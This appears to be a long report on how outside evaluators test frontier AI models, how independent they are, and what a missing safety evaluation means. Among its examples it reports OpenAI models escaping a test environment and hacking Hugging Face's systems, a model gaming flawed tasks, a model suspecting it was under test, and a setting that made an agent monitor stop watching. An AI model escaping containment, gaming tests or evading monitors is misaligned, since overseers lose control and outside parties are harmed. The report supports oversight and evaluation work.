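Seven experts graded nine large AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Only one of the index's six parts, on risk assessment, deals with how companies test for danger. Three of that part's six indicators concern outsiders: whether anyone independent reviews the company's own evaluations, whether outsiders test the model before release, and whether the company rewards people who report flaws.

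Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment. OpenAI was slightly ahead of the other two because it had a broader range of tests and outside testers. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai received an F because the reviewers had little or nothing to assess.

The reviewers found gaps even among the leading companies. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model they considered, so none had measured directly how much that model helped people do something dangerous. Almost no company had an independent review of its own safety evaluations. An independent reviewer checks whether the company's tests were sound and whether its conclusions follow, while an outside tester runs new tests on the model. A company can therefore have several outside testers but no independent check on its own evaluations.

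Timing was another problem. Only OpenAI disclosed when its outside testing took place relative to its own staff's use of a model, and it reported that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. OpenAI is open to criticism on this point because it disclosed the timing, but the other companies may deserve the same criticism.

Grades have drawbacks as a way of counting. The experts chose their own weights, not all of them graded every part, and the Future of Life Institute published only the averages, so a company can't tell which indicators lowered its grade. The institute also assumed that what companies reported was true. Five companies answered its survey (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai), and the reviewers had only public evidence for grading the other four. Those four could object that a company that tests thoroughly in private gets the same F as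 one that doesn't test at all. The institute largely concedes this, writing that it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, but the objection is weaker because the four didn't return the survey.

A company might also object to the institute's own views. One indicator in the information-sharing part records whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Many people would regard that as a political position. The indicator doesn't count toward the risk-assessment grade, which is a good reason to use that grade rather than the overall one.

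Two older surveys from Stanford University provide less information about missing evaluations. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, from how they built a model to how people use it. According to Reuel and colleagues, its 2024 edition covered 14 models and recorded risk evaluations only in broad terms, such as whether the developer had evaluated unintentional harm. A developer could satisfy that indicator without readers learning which harms it had looked for. The other survey, the annual AI Index, had already noted patchy reporting on subjects such as bias and privacy, and the detailed scoring of 186 releases was partly an attempt to document this in more detail.

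### Comparing the figures

| Count | What it covers | What it measures | Main figures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 prominent agents, to 31 December 2025 | Public information about each agent | 25 with no internal safety results; 23 with no outside testing information; 135 of 240 safety fields empty | Whether anyone tested the underlying model |
| Reuel and colleagues | 186 release reports and 248 later sources, to October 2025 | Detail on seven social-impact topics, from 0 to 3 | Averages of 0.77 (first-party) and 2.64 (third-party) | How many models outsiders never tested |
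| *Evaluation Cards* | 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, to 4 June 2026 | Who reported each benchmark result | 98.2% of tested pairs with one reporting party; 51.9% of 181 comparable cases in disagreement | How many models have no safety result |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine large companies, to 3 June 2026 | Expert grades for risk assessment | Three grades of C+, four of F | What companies test in private |

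None of the four counts includes evidence from after 4 June 2026.

Two of the rows seem to conflict on how much safety testing outsiders do. In *Evaluation Cards*, 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, which test whether a model can carry out tasks, come only from the developer, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. This suggests that outsiders do most of the published safety testing, but Staufer and colleagues found documented outside testing for only three of 30 agents.

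Both can be right because they count different things. Suppose a university runs a safety benchmark on a GPT model, and a software company builds an office agent on the same model. The university's result goes into the database as a third-party safety result. The agent's entry in the index stays blank because nobody outside the company has tested the agent itself.

The percentages also have different denominators. The index's are out of 30 products, so a product without a test is still counted. The database's are out of existing results, so a model that nobody has tested for safety doesn't affect the 0.8%. If outsiders had run a safety benchmark on only 1% of models and developers had published no safety benchmark results, the developer-only share would be 0%, even though 99% of models had no result.

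Differences in effort probably explain part of the pattern too. Once someone has written a safety benchmark, running it on another model takes little work, and an academic group can test dozens of models. An attack on a working agent, or a trial with human volunteers, takes far more time and often needs the developer's cooperation. A buyer who finds a benchmark result for a popular model can reasonably expect that an outsider produced it. The harder tests are the most likely to be missing, and they matter more for an agent with access to company accounts.

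The counts also rank companies differently. DeepSeek's release reports averaged 0.77 for detail on social impact, well above Anthropic's 0.51, but DeepSeek received an F for risk assessment and Anthropic a C+. Anthropic scored slightly higher on bias and sensitive content, and DeepSeek's lead came mainly from its scores on financial cost and privacy. The experts based their grades mostly on tests for severe dangers and on outside scrutiny. A buyer worried about leaks of personal data and a government worried about biological weapons could each reasonably use the ranking that suits their problem.

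### Chinese and open-weight models

Chinese developers publish less about safety in every count that lists them separately. Release reports from China averaged 0.31 for detail, against 0.72 for those from the United States. Only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a published safety framework. The *AI Safety Index* gave all three Chinese companies it graded an F for risk assessment, including Z.ai, which had answered the survey.

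Staufer and colleagues had two native Chinese speakers check the entries for documents published only in Mandarin, so an English-only search does not explain the weak reporting found among Chinese companies. They still warned that these companies may comply with safety standards without documenting it publicly. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge every company by the habits of American ones. Weak reporting also occurs outside China. The French company Mistral also received an F, and xAI's release reports scored zero on all seven social-impact topics.

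Reuel and colleagues found that American models attracted the most third-party evaluations, followed by Chinese models. Alibaba's models had 134 on sensitive content, compared with 127 for Google's and 101 for Anthropic's. Models from countries with smaller AI industries had far fewer. The researchers attributed these differences mainly to popularity, and acknowledged that their way of choosing models favoured visible ones. A buyer may therefore learn more about a well-known Chinese model from outside studies than from its developer.

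Alibaba's models also attract testers because most are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model and run it, so outsiders need no permission to test them. Open-weight models made up 131 of the 186 releases in the study. After the researchers adjusted for type of organisation, country and other differences, reports on open-weight models were clearly more detailed only on financial cost. On bias, sensitive content and the other topics, the difference was small or too uncertain to support a conclusion.

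These figures cover official releases, not the many modified copies that others make from open-weight models. *Evaluation Cards* covers a wider range of models, but its software treats some compressed copies as the original model. A company that runs a compressed copy could look up the model's name, find safety results and have no way to tell whether anyone had tested the version it uses.

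## Judging whether an evaluation is independent

A buyer who finds an outside test of the right version still has to ask how independent the tester was. The developer may have picked the tester, paid for the work and edited the report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards for frontier models to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or roughly two per card. The same evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some take money from developers whose models they help to test. Much of the funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

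These figures cover only the tests that developers chose to cite and the funding that somebody disclosed. A university study that no system card mentions isn't counted. The figures therefore don't measure how much independent testing exists, but they give a fair idea of what someone who relies on system cards will see.

Seven questions help a reader judge how independent a test was:

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
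|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | Someone other than the developer, or the developer under a lasting commitment to a named evaluator | The developer, for one occasion, without naming the evaluator |
| Who paid? | Someone other than the developer, or the developer at a disclosed fee fixed in advance | Nobody will say, or the payment depends on the result |
| What access did the evaluator have? | The model with and without safeguards, plus any records and staff the claim depends on | Only the public interface, for a claim about what the model could do without safeguards |
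| How long did it last? | Long enough to rerun tests and follow up surprises | A few days, with no account of what the evaluator left undone |
| Which version did the evaluator test? | The released version, or one with a documented match to it | An unidentified early snapshot |
| Who controlled publication? | The evaluator, while the developer could correct facts and redact agreed kinds of secret | The developer, which wrote the summary or could block the report |
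| Who may see the full findings? | Someone with power over management, such as the board or a regulator | Only the team whose work the evaluator examined |

Few evaluations will do well on all seven questions. A bad answer should lower the reader's confidence in the claims it affects, but it doesn't make a result false.

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

A developer normally chooses the outsiders who test its unreleased model, and it may be tempted to choose lenient ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that when reviews are arranged through one-off invitations, companies may be more willing to invite one if they expect good results.

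Readers can't look into either problem if they don't know who the evaluator was. The Future of Life Institute collected companies' terms for outside testing in 2025. Google DeepMind described its testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro as civil society and commercial organisations but did not name them. xAI reported that it had commissioned outside tests of Grok 4 but did not name the testers either. Z.ai named an evaluator, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The academy answers to a Chinese government ministry, which makes it independent of Z.ai, although a foreign buyer may want to consider the government connection.

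Google DeepMind also pays its outside testers for their time, which makes them second parties even if they work carefully. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others. It discloses which arrangement applied and refuses any payment that depends on the results. Donors fund METR, though AI companies also give it free access to their models. An evaluator can hardly avoid that kind of help, since it needs access to a model to test it.

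A fixed, disclosed fee threatens an evaluator's independence much less than a fee that depends on the outcome, but an evaluator that hopes for more work still has a reason to be lenient. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, would help to start. This would weaken the financial link between each company and its evaluator. It would do less to reduce evaluators' dependence on the industry as a whole, especially if the Forum decided who received the money.

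### Access, time and version

The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being checked. Someone using the public version of a model can test whether its safeguards hold. To find out what a criminal could do after getting past them, the evaluator needs the filters switched off, and preferably a "helpful-only" model, one that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Checking how well a company supervises its own AI agents requires internal records and conversations with staff.

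According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI gave at least one outside evaluator a helpful-only version of GPT-5, and the longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks. Google DeepMind allowed up to five weeks but only switched off the filters. xAI reported a helpful-only model, more than five weeks of access, and a final round of tests on the version it released.

xAI's answers are the best of the three on paper. But because it named no evaluators, nobody can compare its description with theirs. The figures are also the most that each company gave anyone, and other evaluators may have had much less.

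Short or low-budget tests can miss much of what a model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute. When the testers let models process 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) instead of 10 million, performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget.

Evaluators also need time to read what the model did. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Its reviewers then found that the model had passed some of them by exploiting flaws in the test, and the estimate fell to about six hours. An evaluator without time for that review would have published the first figure.

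SecureBio sets a good example in how it handles model versions. It asks for a snapshot as close as possible to the product, with the same tools and safeguards, and for another without safety filters or safety training. Its reports state which version each test used. Such labels would have prevented the confusion over o1's system card. Reports on GPT-5 needed them too, because OpenAI gave its evaluators both early checkpoints and final candidates.

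Independence also depends partly on whether the developer could see the evaluator's questions. A company that keeps them could train its next model on them, which would make the next score meaningless. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai reported that they did not keep records of test questions and answers, while OpenAI offered not to keep them if asked, where this was technically feasible. As a further precaution, SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely to itself and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the others.

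### Control over the report

OpenAI's terms for publishing evaluations of GPT-5 depended on when the evaluators tested it. Those who independently tested the released model could publish without OpenAI's approval. Those who tested it before release had signed a confidentiality agreement and needed approval. METR published its full report under this arrangement. OpenAI had the final say over which of the evaluators' findings went into the system card.

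Google DeepMind kept more control. Its outside testers chose their own methods and handed over their data and analysis, but the company's experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports.

Developers have good reasons to check a report before publication, since it may contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. SecureBio lets them identify confidential business information but does not let them remove unfavourable results. It also states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers may not know that anything is missing. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026 without needing approval from the four companies that had given it private information. However, Charnock and colleagues note that the report left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

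Exit clauses are a more serious threat because they would let a developer stop publication altogether, leaving the public to learn only the purpose and dates of the review. Charnock and colleagues accept that an exit clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but they want guarantees that developers can't block findings. If companies could withdraw reports they disliked, the published reports would be more favorable than the full set.

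The public version of a report is often incomplete, so it is important to know who has the full one. METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, for example, drew partly on material that the public never saw. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that unredacted reports should go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Otherwise a serious finding may never reach anyone with the authority to act on it.

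### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose audits of whole companies as well as tests of single models. The auditors would use private information to check a company's claims about safety and security. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whether it is good or bad for the company.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
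|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Policies that staff don't follow; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' internal workings; samples of training logs; decision records; staff from several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
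| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus computer hardware and tamper-evident records, with surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

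The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately, and that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it.

They want auditors to look at the whole company because a correct finding about one part can be misleading about the rest. An auditor might find that a company's main product is well protected but never see a version with weaker filters that the company made for one customer. Or the product might be secure while thieves could copy the model from a poorly guarded research computer.

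The rules on auditors' independence also get stricter at each level. AAL-1 requires standard disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry, and bars auditors from depending too heavily on one source of income. AAL-3 requires funding from someone other than the audited company. For now, buyers will mostly see AAL-1 audits, in which the auditor relies most on the company's word and has the fewest protections against its influence.

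Some of the proposal's authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, evaluation groups that could gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason to look for other views on how much AI companies need to be audited, but it doesn't undermine the description of what each kind of access can reveal.

### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own staff. Charnock and colleagues date the first one at a frontier developer to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The employee found that changing one setting relabelled an agent's activity, so the system no longer monitored it. METR thought outsiders without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have been very unlikely to notice this.

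In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host a team of embedded evaluators permanently, which goes further than Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every three months. They compare this to nuclear power in the United States, where the regulator stations at least two inspectors at every plant. But those inspectors work for the government, while embedded AI evaluators depend on an agreement with the company they examine.

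Evaluators who spend months in a company's offices may also come to see things as its staff do. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, having colleagues outside the company review their findings, and making them wait before they join the company. Senior bank examiners in the United States must similarly wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of evaluation organisations, sets out basic terms. Frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on the findings. Evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose their methods, their access and the terms of the work. Companies should host several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their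 disagreements. These terms are looser than the rule for AAL-3 because they allow a company to pay a flat fee.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that promises of access could also achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if their findings don't influence the company's decisions.

Embedded evaluators also need staff who will talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about whether staff will. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

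The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but either way, employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. A report based on staff interviews should therefore state whether managers were present and what protection the staff had.

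### Why developers limit access

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) makes the developers' case in its report on third-party assessments. It describes outside assessment as a way to confirm a company's claims, add an independent method and bring in extra expertise. It wants assessments to be secure and suited to their purpose, and to complement the company's own work "where appropriate". The main difference from the evaluators' proposals is that phrase, which lets the company decide when outside assessment is appropriate.

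Developers have serious reasons to be cautious. An attacker who stole an evaluator's login details might be able to copy a model or remove its safeguards. Evaluators may also learn how a company trains its models and later join a competitor. A company that volunteers for scrutiny could also create evidence that is used against it in court, a risk that a competitor can avoid by refusing. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, an American bank that a court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

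Evaluators usually run a model inside a "harness", the software that gives it tools and helps it keep track of a long task. A poor harness can hide a model's abilities, so in its playbook OpenAI asks outside testers of its models' capabilities to include at least one run with Codex, its own coding agent. This is a sensible minimum, as long as evaluators can also use other software. OpenAI also asks them to report the model, tools, budget and checks they used, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns".

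The playbook also contains good evidence for deeper access. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead its developer to restrict it. The model answered correctly, but its reasoning, which OpenAI had let Apollo read, showed clear signs in 52% of the samples that it suspected a test. Without this access, Apollo could not have reported the main reason to doubt the model's good behaviour.

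Security concerns are often a better argument for controlling access than for refusing it. Charnock and colleagues argue that having evaluators work on site, on company computers, can be safer than sending them login details over the internet. They would let a company refuse a request for information if it gave the evaluator a specific reason. The evaluation report should state what the company refused and how the refusal affected the conclusions.

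### The dispute over evaluators' ties

Some critics doubt that the evaluation groups are independent. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that most of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members belong to a network that grew with funding from the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has made AI risk one of its main causes. People also move between these groups, their funders and AI companies. Page Hedley, for example, heads the evaluation group Guidelight and previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a funder.

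People involved in the forum replied by pointing to AEF-1, the detailed standard for independent evaluations that the forum had published in December 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's check on employment does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. Other objections are that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that a company can influence today's report by controlling access to its next model.

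Evaluators have partly addressed concerns about their independence. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and gives developers no organisational or financial control over its work. METR lists its supporters, including large general foundations such as Pew and Packard and the UK AI Security Institute. Charnock and colleagues say that so few people have the necessary skills that excluding everyone with a past connection to a frontier company would be impractical. They prefer disclosure and active management of conflicts.

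Disclosure works reasonably well for an evaluator's past jobs and donations, because readers can take them into account. It helps much less when the evaluator depends on the developer for future access. The developer may not invite back an evaluator that publishes a harsh report, and disclosing this doesn't remove the pressure. A contract that guaranteed several years of access would help, as would letting someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

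The funding could also bias results in either direction. A donor who fears an AI catastrophe has little reason to want reassuring reports, while one with shares in an AI company may want them. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* describes how developers can benefit even from alarming results, which make their models look powerful. Leicht thinks this exposes evaluators to suspicion of collaborating with the companies, though the evaluators are not entirely to blame.

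A buyer can usefully check whether a second evaluator with different funders reached a similar conclusion. This is harder because funding is concentrated, so two apparently separate organisations may depend on the same donors.

### Checking one published report

In July 2026, some OpenAI models broke out of their restricted environment during internal testing and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated how the models had behaved and published a report in August. Charnock and colleagues describe the terms of the investigation in enough detail to apply the seven questions.

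- **Choice:** OpenAI agreed to this particular review after the incident. It named both evaluators, but it had made no lasting commitment to either.
- **Payment:** METR relies on donations, which is reassuring. A reader would want the same information about Redwood Research.
- **Access:** The evaluators studied records of what the models did and could put questions to OpenAI. They couldn't run the main model themselves or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.
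- **Time:** They spent six days on site. OpenAI had planned for two, and it agreed to more visits so that they could deal with weaknesses in earlier drafts. There was still far too much material for people to read, and the evaluators gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.
- **Version:** The records came from the incident itself, so there was no doubt that they concerned the right model. But without being able to run it, the evaluators couldn't test whether it would do the same thing again under different conditions.
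- **Publication:** OpenAI could redact any private information beyond an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. This is a very broad right. The report partly makes up for it by discussing how significant the redactions were and what the evaluators couldn't access.
- **Full findings:** OpenAI's staff received these before publication. Charnock and colleagues mention no board or government body that did.

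The report is useful evidence about why the models acted as they did. One of the main motives it identified was to understand how the software that scored them worked. The report is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI could now contain a similar model, because the evaluators had no direct access to the infrastructure data needed to judge that.

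## Working out what a missing evaluation means

Readers of the report on the Hugging Face incident can at least see what the evaluators could not examine. Often there is no report at all, and a buyer cannot tell from its absence whether the provider hid a bad result or nobody thought of testing the model. These explanations support very different conclusions about safety, so a buyer should look for the cause before drawing one.

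| Why there is no published evaluation | What would point to this cause |
|---|---|
| The provider tested the model and withheld the results | It published the same test for earlier models, or it mentions testing but gives no results |
| The provider never ran the test | When asked, it can't name a tester, a method or a date |
| The provider relied on tests of an earlier version | The system card names a different version or calls its results a proxy |
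| The provider refused access | Its terms forbid testing, or evaluators report that it turned them down |
| Outsiders lacked money | They have run cheap benchmarks on the model but no expert attacks or human trials |
| Outsiders lacked legal protection | They have tested similar open-weight models but not this closed one |
| Outsiders weren't interested | The model has few users, and hardly anyone has tested it for anything |

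More than one of these can apply to the same model. A blank may also mean that the results are late. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report, and its fairness results appeared a year and a half later, according to Reuel and colleagues. About 13% of the first-party entries in their data date from after a model's release. Late results are better than none, but many customers have already chosen the model by the time they appear.

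### Why providers publish nothing

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people in autumn 2025 about why results go unreported. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society group, so some were describing developers from the outside. The interviews covered the same social-impact topics as the scores for release reports.

One company employee said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Other answers suggested that some companies withhold information they have. An interviewee at another company called the environment a touchy subject on which companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. The first employee said that bias got reasonable attention but was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another interviewee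 said that evaluations help a company decide how much risk it will tolerate, which it can do without publishing anything.

Some providers would struggle to produce results even if they wanted to. Interviewees said that most of the topics lack good tests and that designing new ones takes a very long time. One of the non-profit employees blamed a shortage of research staff. These explanations are believable for privacy and the working conditions of data labellers, which there are few reliable ways to evaluate. They are less convincing for energy use, because developers reported it in some detail in 2022 and then largely stopped. But one interviewee said that some data-centre operators won't reveal their zip code, which a developer would need to work out the environmental impact of the electricity.

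Companies pay far more attention to offensive content than to how their labellers are paid. Two interviewees said that large companies test for offensive content intensively or worry about it most, and one explained that companies already manage it as a risk because it can damage their reputation. A large company's failure to publish anything on offensive content would therefore be more surprising than its failure to publish anything on labellers' pay.

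The interviews show that all these reasons exist, but not how common each one is. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts and referrals, and all ten worked in Europe or North America. Interviewers were also instructed to show people charts of the reporting trends before asking them to explain the trends, which may have encouraged them to think of reasons for a decline. The interviews also don't show why a provider would leave out a test of whether its model can help with biological weapons, where it might reasonably fear that the details would help an attacker.

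### Why outsiders leave models untested

Outsiders mostly test popular models, as the counts of third-party evaluations showed. An academic also told Reuel and colleagues that some regions have fewer resources for evaluation. Focusing on popular models makes sense, since a flaw in ChatGPT affects more people than a flaw in a model with a thousand users. But it means that the lack of an outside test is almost no evidence about whether an obscure model is safe. If a model has millions of users and has been available for a year, the lack of an outside test needs an explanation.

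A lack of money is one possible explanation for a missing evaluation, especially if the test is slow and expensive. A 2025 opinion piece in Tech Policy Press called the funding of independent assessors "brittle and unsustainable".

An evaluation may also be missing because of the provider's terms of service, which every user accepts. To find out whether a chatbot will write hate speech, a tester has to ask it for hate speech, and the terms usually forbid this whatever the purpose. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven developers and found that such terms let a company close a researcher's account or sue. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating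 whether its system copied existing images. Its terms at the time warned that the company would find anyone who knowingly infringed copyright at its expense and collect money from them.

A suspension can disrupt the rest of a researcher's work, which often depends on the same account. Longpre and colleagues thought that this pushed people towards milder problems and towards models where they were less likely to be suspended. Most of the research they knew of concerned Meta's Llama models, which people could run on their own computers, or OpenAI's, where enforcement was often lax. They based this on informal discussions with other researchers. They acknowledged that these discussions left out anyone whom the terms had deterred altogether, and nobody knows how many studies were never done for this reason.

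Technical barriers can have the same effect. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on chatbots that give health advice to the public, describes how rate limits, bot detection and CAPTCHAs obstruct large tests through a browser. Researchers can use the programming interface instead, but this may bypass the consumer product's memory, routing and safety layers.

### The safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI research in March 2024, modelled on the protection that many companies already gave to people who looked for security flaws. Their proposal had a legal part and a technical part.

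Under the legal part, a company would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. In particular, American companies would give up claims under the laws against unauthorised access to computers and bypassing copyright protections. Meta's and Anthropic's existing policies made the company the sole judge of good faith, which the proposal would not allow. Researchers who broke the law or ignored the reporting rules would lose the protection, so a criminal could gain little by claiming to be a researcher.

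The technical part would protect researchers' accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for the researchers' conduct. Alternatively, the company could run an open appeals process and reinstate anyone it had suspended unfairly. This part would be harder to put into practice, because a company can't easily tell a researcher's request for dangerous content from a criminal's.

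More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. OpenAI extended its existing protection to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft, but Longpre and colleagues still found it unclear which activities this covered. In a June 2024 memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, some of the proposal's supporters asked the US Congress to act. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found in February 2025 that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection. Bommasani and colleagues backed the idea in their June 2025 report for California's governor.

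The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose AI models, gives independent external evaluators some protection. Companies that sign the relevant chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who keep to certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. The companies may not normally delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days after they learn of it. However, the promise appears to cover only evaluators whom a company has accepted under its own published criteria. Other researchers would still have to rely on the ordinary terms of service.

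HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Customers that choose to adopt it promise to take no legal action, to waive some of their terms, and to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorised work. The announcement named Anthropic as a customer but did not name any company that had adopted the safe harbour.

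Since 2022, American prosecutors have had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. Someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias, for example, isn't obviously looking for a security flaw. CyberScoop also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control over outside testing than HackerOne's framework would. OpenAI selected its own network of testers, some of whom might work as little as five hours a year.

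Even researchers who find a flaw may not reach the people who need to know about it. For their FLARE-AI proposal, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know about the existing channels.

Researchers' protection from reprisals has improved since 2024, but it still depends heavily on the company, the type of flaw and whether the company has approved the researcher. To judge whether fear of reprisals explains a missing evaluation, a buyer can read the provider's terms and flaw-reporting policy. If these forbid attempts to bypass safeguards and make no exception for research, the provider is partly responsible for the lack of outside tests.

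### When silence is bad news

Economists have a well-known argument that buyers should assume the worst when a seller publishes nothing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a version of it in 1981. Suppose ten sellers have products with safety scores from 1 to 10. Each seller knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, but can't lie about it. If nobody publishes, buyers will treat every product as average, at 5.5. Sellers with scores of 6 or more then gain by publishing.

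Buyers can work out that the remaining unpublished scores run from 1 to 5, with an average of 3. The sellers with a 4 or 5 now have a reason to publish, and when they do, the average of the rest falls to 2. The seller with a 3 publishes next, then the seller with a 2. That leaves only the worst product, whose seller gains nothing by staying silent because buyers have already guessed its score.

If this worked for AI models, no law would have to require disclosure, and every missing evaluation would be a sign of danger. But the argument depends on several conditions that often don't hold:

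- **The seller knows the answer, and buyers know that it does.** Many providers have never run the test. If buyers can't tell ignorance from concealment, a provider with a bad result can pass for one that never looked.
- **Publishing costs nothing.** A good evaluation is expensive, and a detailed report may help attackers, competitors or someone who wants to sue. A provider with a safe model may decide that publishing isn't worth it.
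- **Buyers can check the claim.** A provider that can choose an easy test or a convenient version can publish a good score for a bad model.
- **Buyers notice silence and punish it.** Anyone who chooses on price and performance gives the provider no reason to publish safety results.
- **Everyone agrees on what a good result is.** On a single scale from 1 to 10, they would. But a model that refuses more requests may seem safer to a school and less useful to a hospital.

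A large provider comes closest to meeting these conditions if it has staff to run evaluations, publishes a system card with every major release and has customers who read it. If that provider reported a test for its last five models but omits it for the sixth, it almost certainly knows how to run the test and can afford to. The omission may have an innocent reason, such as every new model now passing the test, but the provider can explain that in a sentence.

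### An invented example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much silence should change a buyer's mind. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that 10% of models like the one a buyer is considering have a serious hazard. A rich provider publishes an evaluation 80% of the time when its model is safe and 30% of the time when it is hazardous. It is therefore silent 20% of the time about safe models and 70% of the time about hazardous ones. When it publishes nothing, the chance of a hazard is

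(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.07 ÷ 0.25 = 28%

Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be hazardous and 900 safe. The provider would be silent about 70 of the hazardous models and 180 of the safe ones, so 28% of the models it was silent about (70 of 250) would be hazardous.

Suppose a small provider publishes evaluations for only 10% of its safe models and 5% of its hazardous ones. If 10% of 1,000 such models are hazardous, it will publish no evaluation for 95 hazardous models and 810 safe ones. The chance that a model without a published evaluation is hazardous is therefore 95 out of 905, or about 10.5%, hardly different from the original 10%.

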